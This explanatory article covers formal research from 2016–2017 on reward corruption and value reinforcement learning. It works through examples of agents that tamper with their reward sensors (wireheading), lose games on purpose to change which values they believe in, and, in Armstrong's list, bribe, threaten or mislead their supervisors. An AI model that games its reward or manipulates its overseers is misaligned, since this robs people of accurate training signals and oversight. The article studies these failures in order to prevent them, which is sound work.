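# Models of reward corruption and value reinforcement learning, 2016 to 2017

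## What problem were these models built to study?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to do a task by scoring what it does. The program, called the agent, acts on its surroundings, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to get more of it. This is useful because a person who cannot define a clean house can still say how pleased they are with the cleaning. But the agent learns to increase the reward, and if the reward can differ from what the person wanted, a good enough agent may collect a lot of reward while doing very little of what they wanted.

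In 2016 and 2017, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University published two mathematical models of this failure, the second with three co-authors at the AI company DeepMind. The first model concerns an agent that could falsify its own reward and how to remove its incentive to do so. The second concerns whether an agent can still learn what it should do when its rewards may be false for any reason.

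### The chess agent

The running example in Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) is an agent that plays chess. It gets reward 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

A *state* is a complete description of the situation. For a chess program, that would normally mean the position on the board, but here the state also includes the condition of the agent's own sensors, which is important in these models. An *action* is anything the agent can do to change the state, such as moving a piece. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action, given what it has seen so far. A *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability with which each action leads from one state to another, and a function that assigns a reward to each state. "Markov"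 means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the agent reached that state.

These models distinguish between two kinds of reward. The agent is meant to serve the values of a *supervisor*, which can be a person or a program. In the chess case, this might be a judge who looks at the board. The *true reward* of a state is the number those values assign to it, and the *observed reward* is the number the agent receives. The 2016 paper calls the supervisor the "principal" and the true reward the "inner reward". People who train such agents normally assume that the two numbers are the same.

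An agent that is unsure what an action will lead to can compare actions by their *expected value*: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up. Say a move gives a 60% chance of winning, a 30% chance of losing and a 10% chance of a draw. Its expected reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × (-1) + 0.1 × 0, which is 0.3. In general, a reinforcement learner that takes one action and then receives one reward picks the action $a$ with the highest

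$$V^{\mathrm{RL}}(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} r \cdot B(r \mid s),$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is the agent's probability that the action leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is its probability of then observing reward $r$.

An agent can also be unsure what the supervisor wants. A Bayesian agent handles this with a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to the possibilities before seeing the evidence, and a *posterior*, the probabilities it assigns afterwards. It computes the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose the chess agent starts with a probability of 2/3 that its supervisor dislikes it losing and 1/3 that its supervisor likes it losing. It loses a game and observes a reward of -1. Under the second hypothesis the reward would have been 1, so the posterior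 probability of that hypothesis is 0 and that of the first is 1.

### Why a reward maximiser would rather have the sensor

Suppose the chess agent can also reprogram its reward sensor to always report 1. It believes this has a 95% chance of working, and that if it fails, it will lose the game and observe -1. The expected reward is 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9, compared with 0.3 for the legitimate move, so the agent reprograms the sensor. The formula includes only the observed reward, so nothing in it marks this as cheating. This is called *wireheading*: the agent raises its observed reward by interfering with the signal instead of doing the task. A moderately intelligent agent will just try to win, because it either doesn't think of reprogramming the sensor or can't do it, so Everitt and Hutter do not claim that every chess program is at risk.

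A natural way to study the problem is in an agent with no computational limits, such as AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is an idealised reward maximiser that considers every computer program that could be generating its observations. It halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more, and discards programs that contradict its experience. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the remaining programs. No computer can run AIXI because the calculation is uncomputable, but increasingly capable learners might approach its behaviour. AIXI maximises only the sum of the rewards it receives. If some sequence of actions would give it control of the reward signal, it will in time rate that sequence above winning at chess or anything else its supervisor hoped to encourage with rewards. Eliezer Yudkowsky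 made a similar argument about AIXI well before the formal work, according to LessWrong (2020).

Ring and Orseau (2011) formalized the argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They placed a device called the delusion box between the world and the agent's senses. Each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other is a program that the box runs on the world's output before the agent sees it. The program initially changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with any other program, including one that sets every reward to 1, the maximum in their setting.

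Will it? Let $p$ be the agent's probability that it has such a box, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects to average if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$, because it yields the full reward of 1 if the box is there. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The first quantity overtakes the second when

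$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

So an agent that expects to earn half the maximum reward by honest work will tamper by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box, while one that already earns nearly the maximum has to be nearly certain before it tampers.

Ring and Orseau consider three other kinds of agent with access to the same box. An agent whose goal is to make certain observations uses the box to produce them, and one that tries to predict its inputs uses it to make them predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge of its environment has a reason to leave the box alone, because it would learn nothing from inputs it wrote itself. The problem therefore also arises for aims other than reward, when an agent can satisfy them by rewriting its own inputs. Ring and Orseau present these claims as "statements" and "arguments" more than as theorems, and they assume at this stage that the agent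 cannot die, so it has nothing to lose by using the box.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis from the Australian National University, provides a small working demonstration, using scaled-down versions of AIXI and its relatives that run in a web browser. The agent searches a maze of tiles for a dispenser that pays out reward. To demonstrate wireheading, Aslanides added a tile that lets the agent alter its own sensors, after which every reward reads as roughly $10^{16}$, the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser as usual until the special tile is within six steps, then heads straight for the tile. From then on every action brings the maximum reward, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Aslanides designed the demonstration to illustrate the argument, and it provides little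 evidence beyond that, because he placed the tile in the maze himself and the agent was built to maximise reward. It doesn't show whether a trained system would find a shortcut that nobody had laid out for it.

### Two earlier remedies

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 to take the reward out of the agent's aim altogether. His agent has a *utility function*, which scores states of the world themselves and not the signals the agent receives about them. It picks the action with the highest

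$$V_u(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a)\, u(s),$$

where $u(s)$ is the utility of state $s$. No $r$ appears anywhere. Give a chess agent utility 1 for won positions and -1 for lost ones, and it gains nothing by fixing its sensor, because a lost position with the sensor stuck at 1 is still a lost position. Everitt and Hutter compare this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives anyone who enters it the most pleasant delusions and leaves them useless to the real world. A reward maximiser would go in. A utility agent would stay out.

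Somebody has to write $u$, though, and while that is simple enough for chess, nobody knows how to do it for a task like making people happy. There is also a technical obstacle. The agent itself evaluates $u$, so $u$ has to work on the agent's internal representation of the world, and if that representation is a neural network, its designers may not know how to read it. Reward avoids both problems because the supervisor only has to look at the result and score it. The agent also needs an accurate model of its environment, as Hibbard grants in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He replies that an agent without one has more basic problems than wireheading, since it could mistake a pistol for a hair dryer.

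The other remedy was to let the agent learn the utility function, which Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, had already suggested. Such a *value learner* has a prior over many candidate utility functions and treats its observations as evidence about which one is right. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes its aim as

$$\sum_{w} P(w \mid e, a) \sum_{u} u(w)\, P(C(u) \mid w).$$

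Here $w$ is a way the world might turn out, $e$ is the evidence so far, and $C(u)$ is the claim that $u$ is the correct utility function. The agent scores each possible world by every candidate function, weighted by how probable that function would be in that world. This keeps an advantage of each of the two designs, since nobody has to write the function and the agent's goal is still about the world. But the last factor brings the problem back, because the agent's actions partly determine which world it ends up in, and therefore how probable each function looks.

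Armstrong shows what can go wrong with a deliberately grotesque example. An agent gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers which function is correct, and it already foresees that they will answer "cake". If it asks, it will come to value only cake and will bake one, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it remains undecided and causes three deaths, which score half of 3, or 1.5. So it does not ask. Had cakes been the easy option, the agent would have been eager for the answer and would have given something up to get it. (A cruder version of the mistake, which Armstrong thinks some formulations, Dewey's among them, leave room for, has the agent judge its future actions by its present uncertainty. Such an agent avoids asking even when it can't predict the answer.)

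This agent has not tampered with a sensor. Armstrong lists ways a capable agent could get the answers it prefers: choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, asking leading questions, bribing or threatening them, and finally taking over the communication channel. Most of these methods influence the person answering and leave the channel intact.

The chess agent can use its sensor to steer what it learns. Suppose it fixes the sensor to report 1 and then loses on purpose. If it takes the observed reward at face value, the Bayesian calculation above now favors the opposite conclusion, and the agent becomes certain that its supervisor likes it to lose, which is an easier goal than winning. Everitt and Hutter point out that the same problem threatens schemes in which the agent learns by watching what people do or by asking them what to do, because it can also tamper with that evidence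 until an easier goal seems correct. Their table of designs rates value learning "depends" both for ease of control and for avoiding wireheading.

### The two papers

In their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter ask whether one agent can be as easy to direct as a reinforcement learner and have as little incentive to tamper with its sensor as a utility agent. Their proposal, *value reinforcement learning*, is a value learner that uses the reward signal as evidence. They restrict it to what they call consistency-preserving actions, which is meant to remove the gain from tampering. They presented the proposal at the Ninth International Conference on Artificial General Intelligence in New York that July, and Springer published the proceedings. A longer version has the omitted proofs and some further constructions.

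*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* followed a year later, in 2017. Everitt and Hutter wrote it with Victoria Krakovna, Shane Legg and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. Orseau was one of the two researchers who had devised the delusion box. The paper appeared in the AI and autonomy track of the proceedings of IJCAI 2017, a general conference on artificial intelligence. A longer report dated August 2017 contains the proofs.

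*Reward corruption* means any mismatch between true and observed reward, and wireheading is only one cause. Everitt and colleagues start from a real case, an agent trained on a boat-racing game. The agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, which earned it a lot of observed reward while it lost every race. They add an imaginary house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. Neither machine needs to be especially intelligent or to aim at tampering with its reward channel. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, had also treated corrupt reward as a problem for quite limited systems.

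Most reinforcement learning methods tolerate ordinary noise in the reward because errors in both directions average out. The boat, however, gets its undeserved reward on every lap, so more laps will not correct the error. The 2017 paper therefore asks when an agent can learn to do well by the true reward even though the rewards it observes may be corrupt. It models this problem as a corrupt-reward Markov decision process (CRMDP), which is an ordinary Markov decision process with an added function that can falsify the reward in each state. The 2016 paper assumed that the reward arrives intact unless the agent deliberately interferes. The 2017 paper drops that assumption, and its sources of false reward include a supervisor whom someone has deceived or improperly influenced.

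## How does value reinforcement learning remove the incentive to tamper?

Everitt and Hutter remove their agent's incentive to tamper by restricting which actions it may consider, and they define the restriction using only the agent's beliefs. They prove that without this restriction, their value learner has exactly as much reason to falsify its reward as an ordinary reinforcement learner, even though it scores the state of the world and treats the reward only as evidence about which scoring is right.

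### From the state to the observed reward

In the model, the agent takes a single action $a$, which leaves the world in a state $s$, and then receives a single reward. The supervisor judges the state by a utility function $u^*$, so the true reward is $u^*(s)$. The agent does not know $u^*$.

The agent doesn't receive this number. It receives

$$r = d_s(u^*(s)),$$

where $d_s$ is the *delusion function*, the part of the state that turns true reward into observed reward. A working sensor corresponds to the identity function $d^{\mathrm{id}}$, which passes on whatever comes in. A sensor stuck at 1 corresponds to $d^1$, which returns 1 for every input. There are many other possibilities, such as a sensor that swaps wins and losses or one that reports every draw as a win.

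The delusion function has the subscript $s$ because the sensor is part of the world. Everitt and Hutter split a state into the delusion function and the *inner state*, which covers the chessboard and everything else outside the sensor. By moving a limb, the agent can change the board, the sensor or both. Tampering is therefore a possible effect of an ordinary action, and the model needs no separate category for it.

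### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about values

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, the $B$ of the earlier formulas, predicts which state an action will lead to and which reward the agent will observe there. Any reinforcement learner that plans with a model of its environment already has something like $B$. The second, $C$, is about what the supervisor values, and starts from a prior $C(u)$ over a set of candidate utility functions. Slides on the paper from June 2016, credited to Everitt and Hutter, label $B$ "physics" and $C$ "ethics".

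A utility function assigns exactly one reward to each state. So $C(r \mid s, u)$, the probability that state $s$ merits reward $r$ if $u$ is the right function, is 1 when $u(s) = r$ and 0 otherwise. Adding up the candidates that agree on $r$ gives the agent's overall probability that the state merits that reward:

$$C(r \mid s) = \sum_{u} C(u)\, C(r \mid s, u).$$

The model also makes $C(u)$ independent of the state. Simply ending up somewhere tells the agent nothing about the supervisor's values until a reward arrives. When one does, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

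$$C(u \mid s, r) = \frac{C(r \mid s, u)}{C(r \mid s)}\, C(u).$$

The agent throws out every utility function that would have assigned a different reward to the state, and rescales the probabilities of the remaining ones to add up to 1.

A correct posterior would use the true reward as evidence about $u^*$, but the agent never sees the true reward, so Everitt and Hutter use the observed reward in this formula instead. The agent therefore reads every reward as if its sensor were working, even when it has just broken the sensor itself. They justify this substitution only later, after they have removed the incentive to break the sensor.

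### Why learning from the reward is not enough

The agent values an action by

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s).$$

To compute this, the agent considers each state the action could lead to and each reward it could observe there. It scores the state by the utility functions it would believe in after observing that reward, rather than those it believes in now, and averages the results.

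Suppose the agent may take any action and picks the one with the highest $V(a)$. This looks quite different from maximising reward, since the last factor in the formula is the utility of a state. It is the same thing, though, and the proof is short. Take one state $s$ and one observed reward $r$. The posterior is zero for every utility function with $u(s) \neq r$, so all the functions still in play give this state a utility of exactly $r$. The average of a set of numbers that all equal $r$ is $r$:

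$$\sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s) = r \sum_u C(u \mid s, r) = r.$$

Putting this back into the value function leaves

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s)\, r = V^{\mathrm{RL}}(a),$$

which is the value function of the ordinary reward maximiser. (The proof tacitly requires that at least one candidate function assigns $r$ to $s$. If none does, no function survives the update and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero.)

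A reward maximiser and an unconstrained value learner therefore make identical choices. The reward maximiser tampers with its sensor because it will then observe a high reward. The value learner does so because it will then believe in a utility function that rates its situation highly, and it counts this belief as success.

The chess agent provides a small example to calculate with. Possible rewards are -1, 0 and 1. The agent can bring about either a neutral position or a loss, and it can also set its sensor to any function from the three rewards to the three rewards. It knows exactly what each action will do. There are two candidate utility functions, which agree about the neutral position and disagree about losing:

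| | Prior | Neutral position | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 2/3 | 0 | -1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The true function is $u_1$, which the agent's prior already favors, and the desired action is to choose the neutral position. With a working sensor, that position gives an observed reward of 0 under either function, so the agent learns nothing, and the action has a value of 0.

Now let the agent lose on purpose with the sensor stuck at 1. It is certain to observe a reward of 1. The function $u_1$ gives a loss -1, so that observation rules it out, and

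$$C(u_2 \mid \text{loss}, 1) = \frac{\tfrac13 \cdot 1}{\tfrac23 \cdot 0 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1} = 1.$$

The value of the action is $0 \cdot (-1) + 1 \cdot 1 = 1$. This is higher than the value of the neutral position, so the agent deliberately loses the game.

This is perverse because the agent knows in advance that it will observe 1 whichever function is right. The observation therefore cannot favour either function, yet the agent will treat it as proof of the less likely one. Everitt and Hutter distinguish this from tampering by an agent whose utility function directly rewards a rigged sensor. Here neither function involves the sensor, and the agent rigs it only to change which function it will believe.

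### Comparing the two sets of beliefs

Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that discounts readings from a sensor it has broken. They think this design would probably solve the tampering problem outright, since the agent could maximise the true reward it expects. But the agent would need the probability of each observed reward given the true reward, in every state, and they fear that in most settings nobody could specify those probabilities properly. The designers would have to tell from the agent's internal representation of a state whether the sensor still works, and they may not be able to read that representation.

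The alternative is to compare $B$ with $C$. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the state merits that reward. A working sensor reports the reward the state merits, so the two probabilities should match, and the model assumes that the designers have built the agent's beliefs so that they do. When the sensor is stuck at 1, the probabilities usually differ. For example, an agent that has no idea which chess positions are wins might give each of the three possible rewards a probability of 1/3, so $C(1 \mid s) = 1/3$. It can still predict with certainty that it will observe a reward of 1, so $B(1 \mid s) = 1$. This gap is a symptom of the tampering, and the agent can calculate it without any concept of a sensor.

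An action $a$ is *consistency-preserving* if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and for every state $s$ that the agent thinks the action might lead to. The repaired agent considers only these actions and takes the one with the highest $V(a)$. The value function is the same as before, and so is the way the agent learns. (There must be at least one consistency-preserving action, or the agent has nothing to choose from.)

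With this approach, the designers only need to be able to get probabilities from the agent. They don't have to list forbidden actions, predict which sequence of limb movements might disturb a sensor, or find the agent's belief about its own sensors inside a representation they can't read.

The condition allows some tampering. Every action that is certain to leave the sensor working satisfies it, but an action that alters the sensor can also satisfy it if the change does not affect the rewards the agent predicts. Everitt and Hutter concede this in a footnote and reply that the agent has no incentive to take such an action, a claim that depends on the theorem below.

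### The proof

Suppose an action is consistency-preserving, and take any state $s$ that might follow it. Before the agent sees its reward, what probability should it expect to give a utility function $u$ afterwards? It weights each possible posterior by the probability of the reward that would produce it, so each reward $r$ contributes

$$B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) = \frac{B(r \mid s)}{C(r \mid s)}\, C(r \mid s, u)\, C(u).$$

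Since $B(r \mid s)$ and $C(r \mid s)$ are equal, they cancel. Adding up the contributions of all the rewards then gives

$$C(u) \sum_r C(r \mid s, u) = C(u),$$

because $u$ assigns exactly one reward to the state, so the terms $C(r \mid s, u)$ add up to 1. The posterior the agent expects is its prior. No consistency-preserving action can push its beliefs about values in a direction it can foresee.

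The main theorem follows by rearranging the value function so that the sum over rewards comes first:

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u u(s) \left[ \sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) \right] = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u C(u)\, u(s).$$

The expression in brackets is the expected posterior, which, as just shown, equals $C(u)$. No reward appears on the right-hand side. If $\bar u(s)$ is the prior-weighted average of the candidate utility functions, the agent maximises the expected value of $\bar u(s)$. This is Hibbard's utility agent with $\bar u$ as its utility function, so Everitt and Hutter claim that their agent avoids wireheading in the same sense as a utility agent does.

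The equivalence with reward maximisation also helps explain the result. With or without the constraint, the agent's value function equals the reward it expects to observe, for any action it can evaluate. The constraint removes every action for which the reward the agent expects to observe in some state differs from the reward it thinks that state merits. Among the remaining actions, maximising the reward it expects to observe also maximises the reward it thinks is merited. The agent is therefore still a reward maximiser in a sense, but it can no longer get reward by tampering.

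The theorem also lets Everitt and Hutter justify using the observed reward as evidence. If sensors go wrong only when the agent deliberately interferes with them, and the agent has no incentive to interfere, then the observed reward will be the true reward and the posterior will be correct. This argument isn't circular, because the proof of the theorem relies on the match between $B$ and $C$ and doesn't assume that the reward is accurate.

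### Why not build in the simpler formula?

The agent ends up maximising $\sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u C(u)\, u(s)$. For a single action, its designers could program it to do that from the start, with no constraint and no posterior. Everitt and Hutter object that this would go wrong once the agent acts repeatedly. If it kept using the same $C(u)$, it would never learn anything about the supervisor's values. If it updated $C(u)$ after each reward, it would maximise a slightly different utility function at each step. It would judge the future by its current function and expect its later self to pursue another, so it would have a reason to avoid learning and, in the extreme case, to modify itself so that it could no longer learn.

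The constrained agent avoids this problem because its value function already scores each outcome by the beliefs the agent will hold when it gets there. Because of the constraint, it makes the same choices as an agent using the prior. However, this is more a reason to prefer one design over another than a result, since the theorem covers only one action and one reward. Everitt and Hutter list the extension to longer sequences as future work.

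### The chess agent under the constraint

In the chess example, the sensor can map each of the three rewards to any of the three, which makes 27 possible sensor settings and 54 actions. The table shows five of them. The values come from the unconstrained value function, and an action passes the test if the rewards the agent predicts match the rewards it believes the position merits. For a loss, the agent assigns probability 2/3 to a merited reward of -1 and probability 1/3 to a merited reward of 1.

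| Position | Sensor | Observed reward the agent predicts | Value | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Works | 0 for certain | 0 | Yes |
| Loss | Works | -1 with probability 2/3, 1 with probability 1/3 | -1/3 | Yes |
| Loss | Stuck at 1 | 1 for certain | 1 | No |
| Loss | Swaps 1 and -1 | 1 with probability 2/3, -1 with probability 1/3 | 1/3 | No |
| Loss | Stuck at -1 | -1 for certain | -1 | No |

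Losing with the sensor stuck at 1 was the unconstrained agent's favourite, and it is no longer available. Among the actions that pass, a loss is worth

$$\tfrac23 \cdot (-1) + \tfrac13 \cdot 1 = -\tfrac13,$$

which is less than the neutral position's 0. The agent now chooses as its supervisor would wish, because its prior favours $u_1$ and it can no longer arrange to be talked out of it.

Everitt and Hutter also state that two kinds of tampering pass the test in this example, one that leaves the sensor stuck at 0 and one that swaps 1 and -1. This is true in the neutral position, where the reward is always 0 and neither change affects it, but not for a loss. There, a sensor stuck at 0 would report a reward that neither utility function allows, and the swap reverses the two probabilities, as the table shows. If the test had allowed the swap, the agent would have gone back to losing on purpose,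 because its own value function assigns 1/3 to losing with a reversed sensor. The mistake does not affect the theorem, which depends on the definition and not on the example.

Of the 54 actions, 12 are permitted. Nine of these lead to the neutral position and need only leave the sensor reporting 0 as 0, so it may report anything for 1 and -1. The other three lead to a loss and leave the sensor reporting 1 and -1 correctly, but it may report anything for 0. Ten of the 12 therefore involve some tampering with the sensor, but only with readings that the agent knows will not come up.

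### Armstrong's principle

The property in the proof, that the expected posterior equals the prior, is a version of what Armstrong had called "conservation of expected ethics" the year before. He took it from a basic fact about evidence. Suppose an agent is about to learn whether some observation $o$ occurs, and cares about a hypothesis $h$. Its expected probability for $h$ afterwards is

$$P(h \mid o)\,P(o) + P(h \mid \neg o)\,P(\neg o) = P(h).$$

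If making an observation might raise an agent's confidence in a hypothesis, failing to make it must lower that confidence by enough to balance, so the agent can't expect to become more confident on average. Armstrong proposed the same rule for values. For every utility function $u$ and every action $a$, the expected probability that $u$ is correct, given that the agent takes $a$, should equal its current probability. An agent that obeys this rule can ask a question that will settle which utility function is correct, as long as it doesn't know in advance what the answer will be.

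A Bayesian agent can still violate this balance, because it holds only for facts that don't depend on the agent's own decisions. Armstrong's *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* gives the example of a child who wants to steal a cookie. The child strongly suspects that its parents will say stealing is wrong, so it takes the cookie without asking. This choice is rational if the child gives stealing a value of 1 when nobody has forbidden it and -1 when somebody has, and gives leaving the cookie alone a value of 0. Similarly, nobody can change their expected estimate of how many pulsars the galaxy had last year, but a sufficiently powerful being could change its estimate for next year by building some. Armstrong's principle requires the agent to treat right and wrong as facts that, like last year's number of pulsars, its decisions can't affect.

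The unconstrained chess agent breaks the principle somewhat differently, because it predicts rewards with $B$ but interprets them with $C$. An ordinary Bayesian uses one set of probabilities for both, so the terms in the proof cancel automatically. When the chess agent rigs its sensor, the two sets differ, the terms no longer cancel, and its expected probability for $u_2$ rises from 1/3 to 1. The constraint prevents this by allowing only actions for which the two sets agree.

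Armstrong found that his principle needed strengthening, because a bias can hide inside an average. Take the agent that is evenly divided between cakes and deaths, but suppose now that either could be the easy option. It can produce three units of one and only one unit of the other, and it will find out which is which before it acts. Left alone, it produces three of whatever is easy, which has an even chance of being right, for an expected utility of 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source is ready to tell it that the right value is the hard one. Having heard this, it would produce one unit of the hard thing, for a utility of 1. So it avoids the source. Yet its overall probability that cakes are right is 1/2 whether it listens or not, and the principle sees nothing wrong. Armstrong's stronger version therefore requires the balance to hold given any fact $h$:

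$$\mathbb{E}\big(P(C(u) \mid h, a)\big) = P(C(u) \mid h).$$

In this formula, as in the previous section, $C(u)$ is Armstrong's notation for the claim that $u$ is correct. He was unsure how to design an agent that satisfies this condition, or whether it was too strong to be useful.

Everitt and Hutter cite the simpler version but prove something closer to the stronger one, because their balance holds separately in every state that might follow the action. To see why this matters, suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two states. In one, $u_1$ gives 1 and $u_2$ gives -1, and in the other the values are reversed. The two functions are equally likely, and the action also jams the sensor at 1. In either state, the agent becomes certain of the function that gives that state 1. Its probability for $u_1$ is still 1/2 on average, so the simple principle is satisfied, but the agent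 values the action at 1 when its prior would value it at 0. The consistency test rules this action out, because in each state the agent predicts a reward of 1 with certainty but thinks it merited only with probability 1/2.

Ryan Carey pointed out in a comment that the principle is roughly what the philosopher Frank Arntzenius calls Weak Desire Reflection. The principle is not enough to guarantee good behaviour. Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, observed that an AI could satisfy it by building a robot that rewires people at random to answer one way or the other. Later theories of "unriggable" learning had to deal with this weakness.

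### How the agent still learns

An agent whose expected beliefs cannot change can still learn. Its beliefs must stay the same on average over the rewards it might see, but the reward it does see can change them completely. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change one's belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Wireheading would be like looking inside while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

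The chess example shows the same thing. If the agent loses with a working sensor, it expects to observe -1 with probability 2/3, which would make it certain of $u_1$, and 1 with probability 1/3, which would make it certain of $u_2$. Its expected probability for $u_1$ is $\frac23 \cdot 1 + \frac13 \cdot 0 = \frac23$, the same as its current probability, even though no uncertainty will remain after the game.

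In a model with one action, the agent gains this knowledge too late to use it. Everitt and Hutter expect, but do not prove, that an agent acting repeatedly would prefer to be better informed and so would have another reason to leave its sensor alone, because altering a signal can never add information about its source.

A second example in the Everitt and Hutter slides shows how much the constraint protects. The agent doesn't know whether people prefer cake or death and gives each a probability of 1/2. It can bake a cake, kill a person, or kill a person and tamper with its sensor so that it reports 1. The right choice has utility 1 and the wrong one 0. Without the constraint, the agent kills the person, tampers with the sensor and concludes that people wanted death. The constraint rules out tampering because the agent would then predict a reward of 1 with certainty, while believing that a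 reward of 1 is merited with probability 1/2. Baking and killing without tampering each have an expected utility of 1/2, so the agent picks one arbitrarily. If it picks killing, it observes a reward of 0 and correctly learns that people prefer cake.

The agent does not tamper with its evidence here, but it may still kill somebody. The theorem guarantees that the agent will act on its prior and not on evidence it has faked, so how it treats people before it has learned anything depends on how good that prior is.

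The same construction should work for agents that learn from something other than reward. Everitt and Hutter suggest reading $r$ more generally as any signal about values. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, where an agent infers what people want by watching them, $r$ would be the action the supervisor takes. In the version of *apprenticeship learning* where the agent can ask for advice, $r$ would be the action the supervisor recommends. $C(r \mid s, u)$ then becomes the probability that a supervisor with utility function $u$ would take or recommend that action. Everitt and Hutter leave the generalisation as an open question, but for a single action the algebra above carries over, because the proof of the theorem needs only that the probabilities of the possible signals add up to 1 under each utility function. The proof that the unconstrained agent is equivalent to a reward maximiser does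 not carry over, since an action isn't a quantity that an agent could maximise.

### A test with twenty states

Everitt and Hutter also programmed a small version of the model. Each of its 20 states combines one of five inner states with one of four sensor settings. The sensor can work normally, reverse the sign of the reward, always report -3 or always report 3. Rewards are whole numbers from -3 to 3. The agent chooses which state to go to. It has ten candidate utility functions, which are flat, sloping, wavy or both sloping and wavy. The programmers built $B$ from a prior that gives simpler functions higher probability.

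The constrained agent had to work out the prior $C(u)$, so the programmers gave it two states in which the sensor was guaranteed to work. In such a state, the probability of observing each reward must equal the total probability of the utility functions that assign that reward to the state. Each state therefore gives seven equations, one per reward. There are ten unknown probabilities $C(u)$, so the agent needed two well-chosen states to determine them all. It solved the equations and recovered the prior to high precision.

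The reward maximiser always went to a state where the sensor reports a reward of 3. The constrained agent took only consistency-preserving actions, and under most parameter settings the only such actions were those that left the sensor working. Even reversing the sign of the sensor's output was usually ruled out, because it preserves consistency only if the agent assigns every reward in that state exactly the same probability as its negative. A prior that favours some utility functions over others will usually break that symmetry.

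The reward maximiser unsurprisingly tampers, because 3 is the highest possible reward and the agent could predict which setting would produce it. The more useful finding is that the consistency test allowed very little tampering here, although in principle it can allow some. This was an easy case, however, because the programmers wrote down what each sensor setting does and built $B$ from it, so the agent's predictions about its own sensors were exactly right. They also told the agent which two states to trust.

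The Everitt and Hutter slides report a similar experiment in which rewards were scaled differently and the agents also acted several times in a row. The constrained agent usually learned the true utility function. The slides attribute its occasional failures to a familiar weakness of Bayesian agents, which can settle on their current beliefs and stop exploring.

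## What does the guarantee of value reinforcement learning depend on?

Value reinforcement learning detects tampering by comparing two sets of beliefs, so the two have to agree whenever the sensor works. Suppose the designers of the chess agent swapped the two priors in $C$, while $B$ still predicted -1 with probability 2/3 for an honest loss. The honest loss would then fail the consistency test, because $C$ would assign a probability of only 1/3 to a merited reward of -1. A loss would pass the test if the sensor swapped 1 and -1.

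### Making the two sets of beliefs agree

Everitt and Hutter sketch two ways for designers to get this agreement. One starts from $B$, which any agent that plans with a model already has. The designers choose a few states in which they are certain that the sensor works, perhaps by running or simulating the agent under controlled conditions, and read off the rewards it predicts there. In each such state $s$, every reward $r_i$ has to satisfy

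$$B(r_i \mid s) = \sum_j C(r_i \mid s, u_j)\, C(u_j).$$

The designers know the left-hand side. They also know each $C(r_i \mid s, u_j)$, which is always 1 or 0. Only the priors $C(u_j)$ are missing. Put the predictions in a vector $\mathbf b$, the ones and zeros in a matrix $\mathbf M$ and the priors in a vector $\mathbf c$, and the equations become

$$\mathbf b = \mathbf M \mathbf c, \qquad \mathbf c = (\mathbf M^T \mathbf M)^{-1}\mathbf M^T \mathbf b.$$

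The second formula is the least-squares solution, which finds the $\mathbf c$ that comes closest to reproducing the agent's predictions. Each extra trusted state adds rows to $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf M$.

For the chess agent, let the trusted state be a loss with a working sensor. With the rewards in the order -1, 0, 1,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2/3 \\ 0 \\ 1/3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} C(u_1) \\ C(u_2) \end{pmatrix},$$

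and the priors are 2/3 and 1/3. If the designers had trusted only the neutral position, they would have learned nothing. Both functions assign 0 to it, so the only equation left is $C(u_1) + C(u_2) = 1$. The trusted states therefore have to include some that the candidate functions disagree about.

The number of trusted states must be at least the number of candidate functions divided by the number of possible rewards. The true minimum is slightly higher because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, which makes one equation per state redundant. With seven possible rewards, ten functions need only two trusted states, but a million would need more than 140,000. An infinite class can't be handled this way without further structure. Designers could also start from an action they trust, such as doing nothing, and use the states it leads to.

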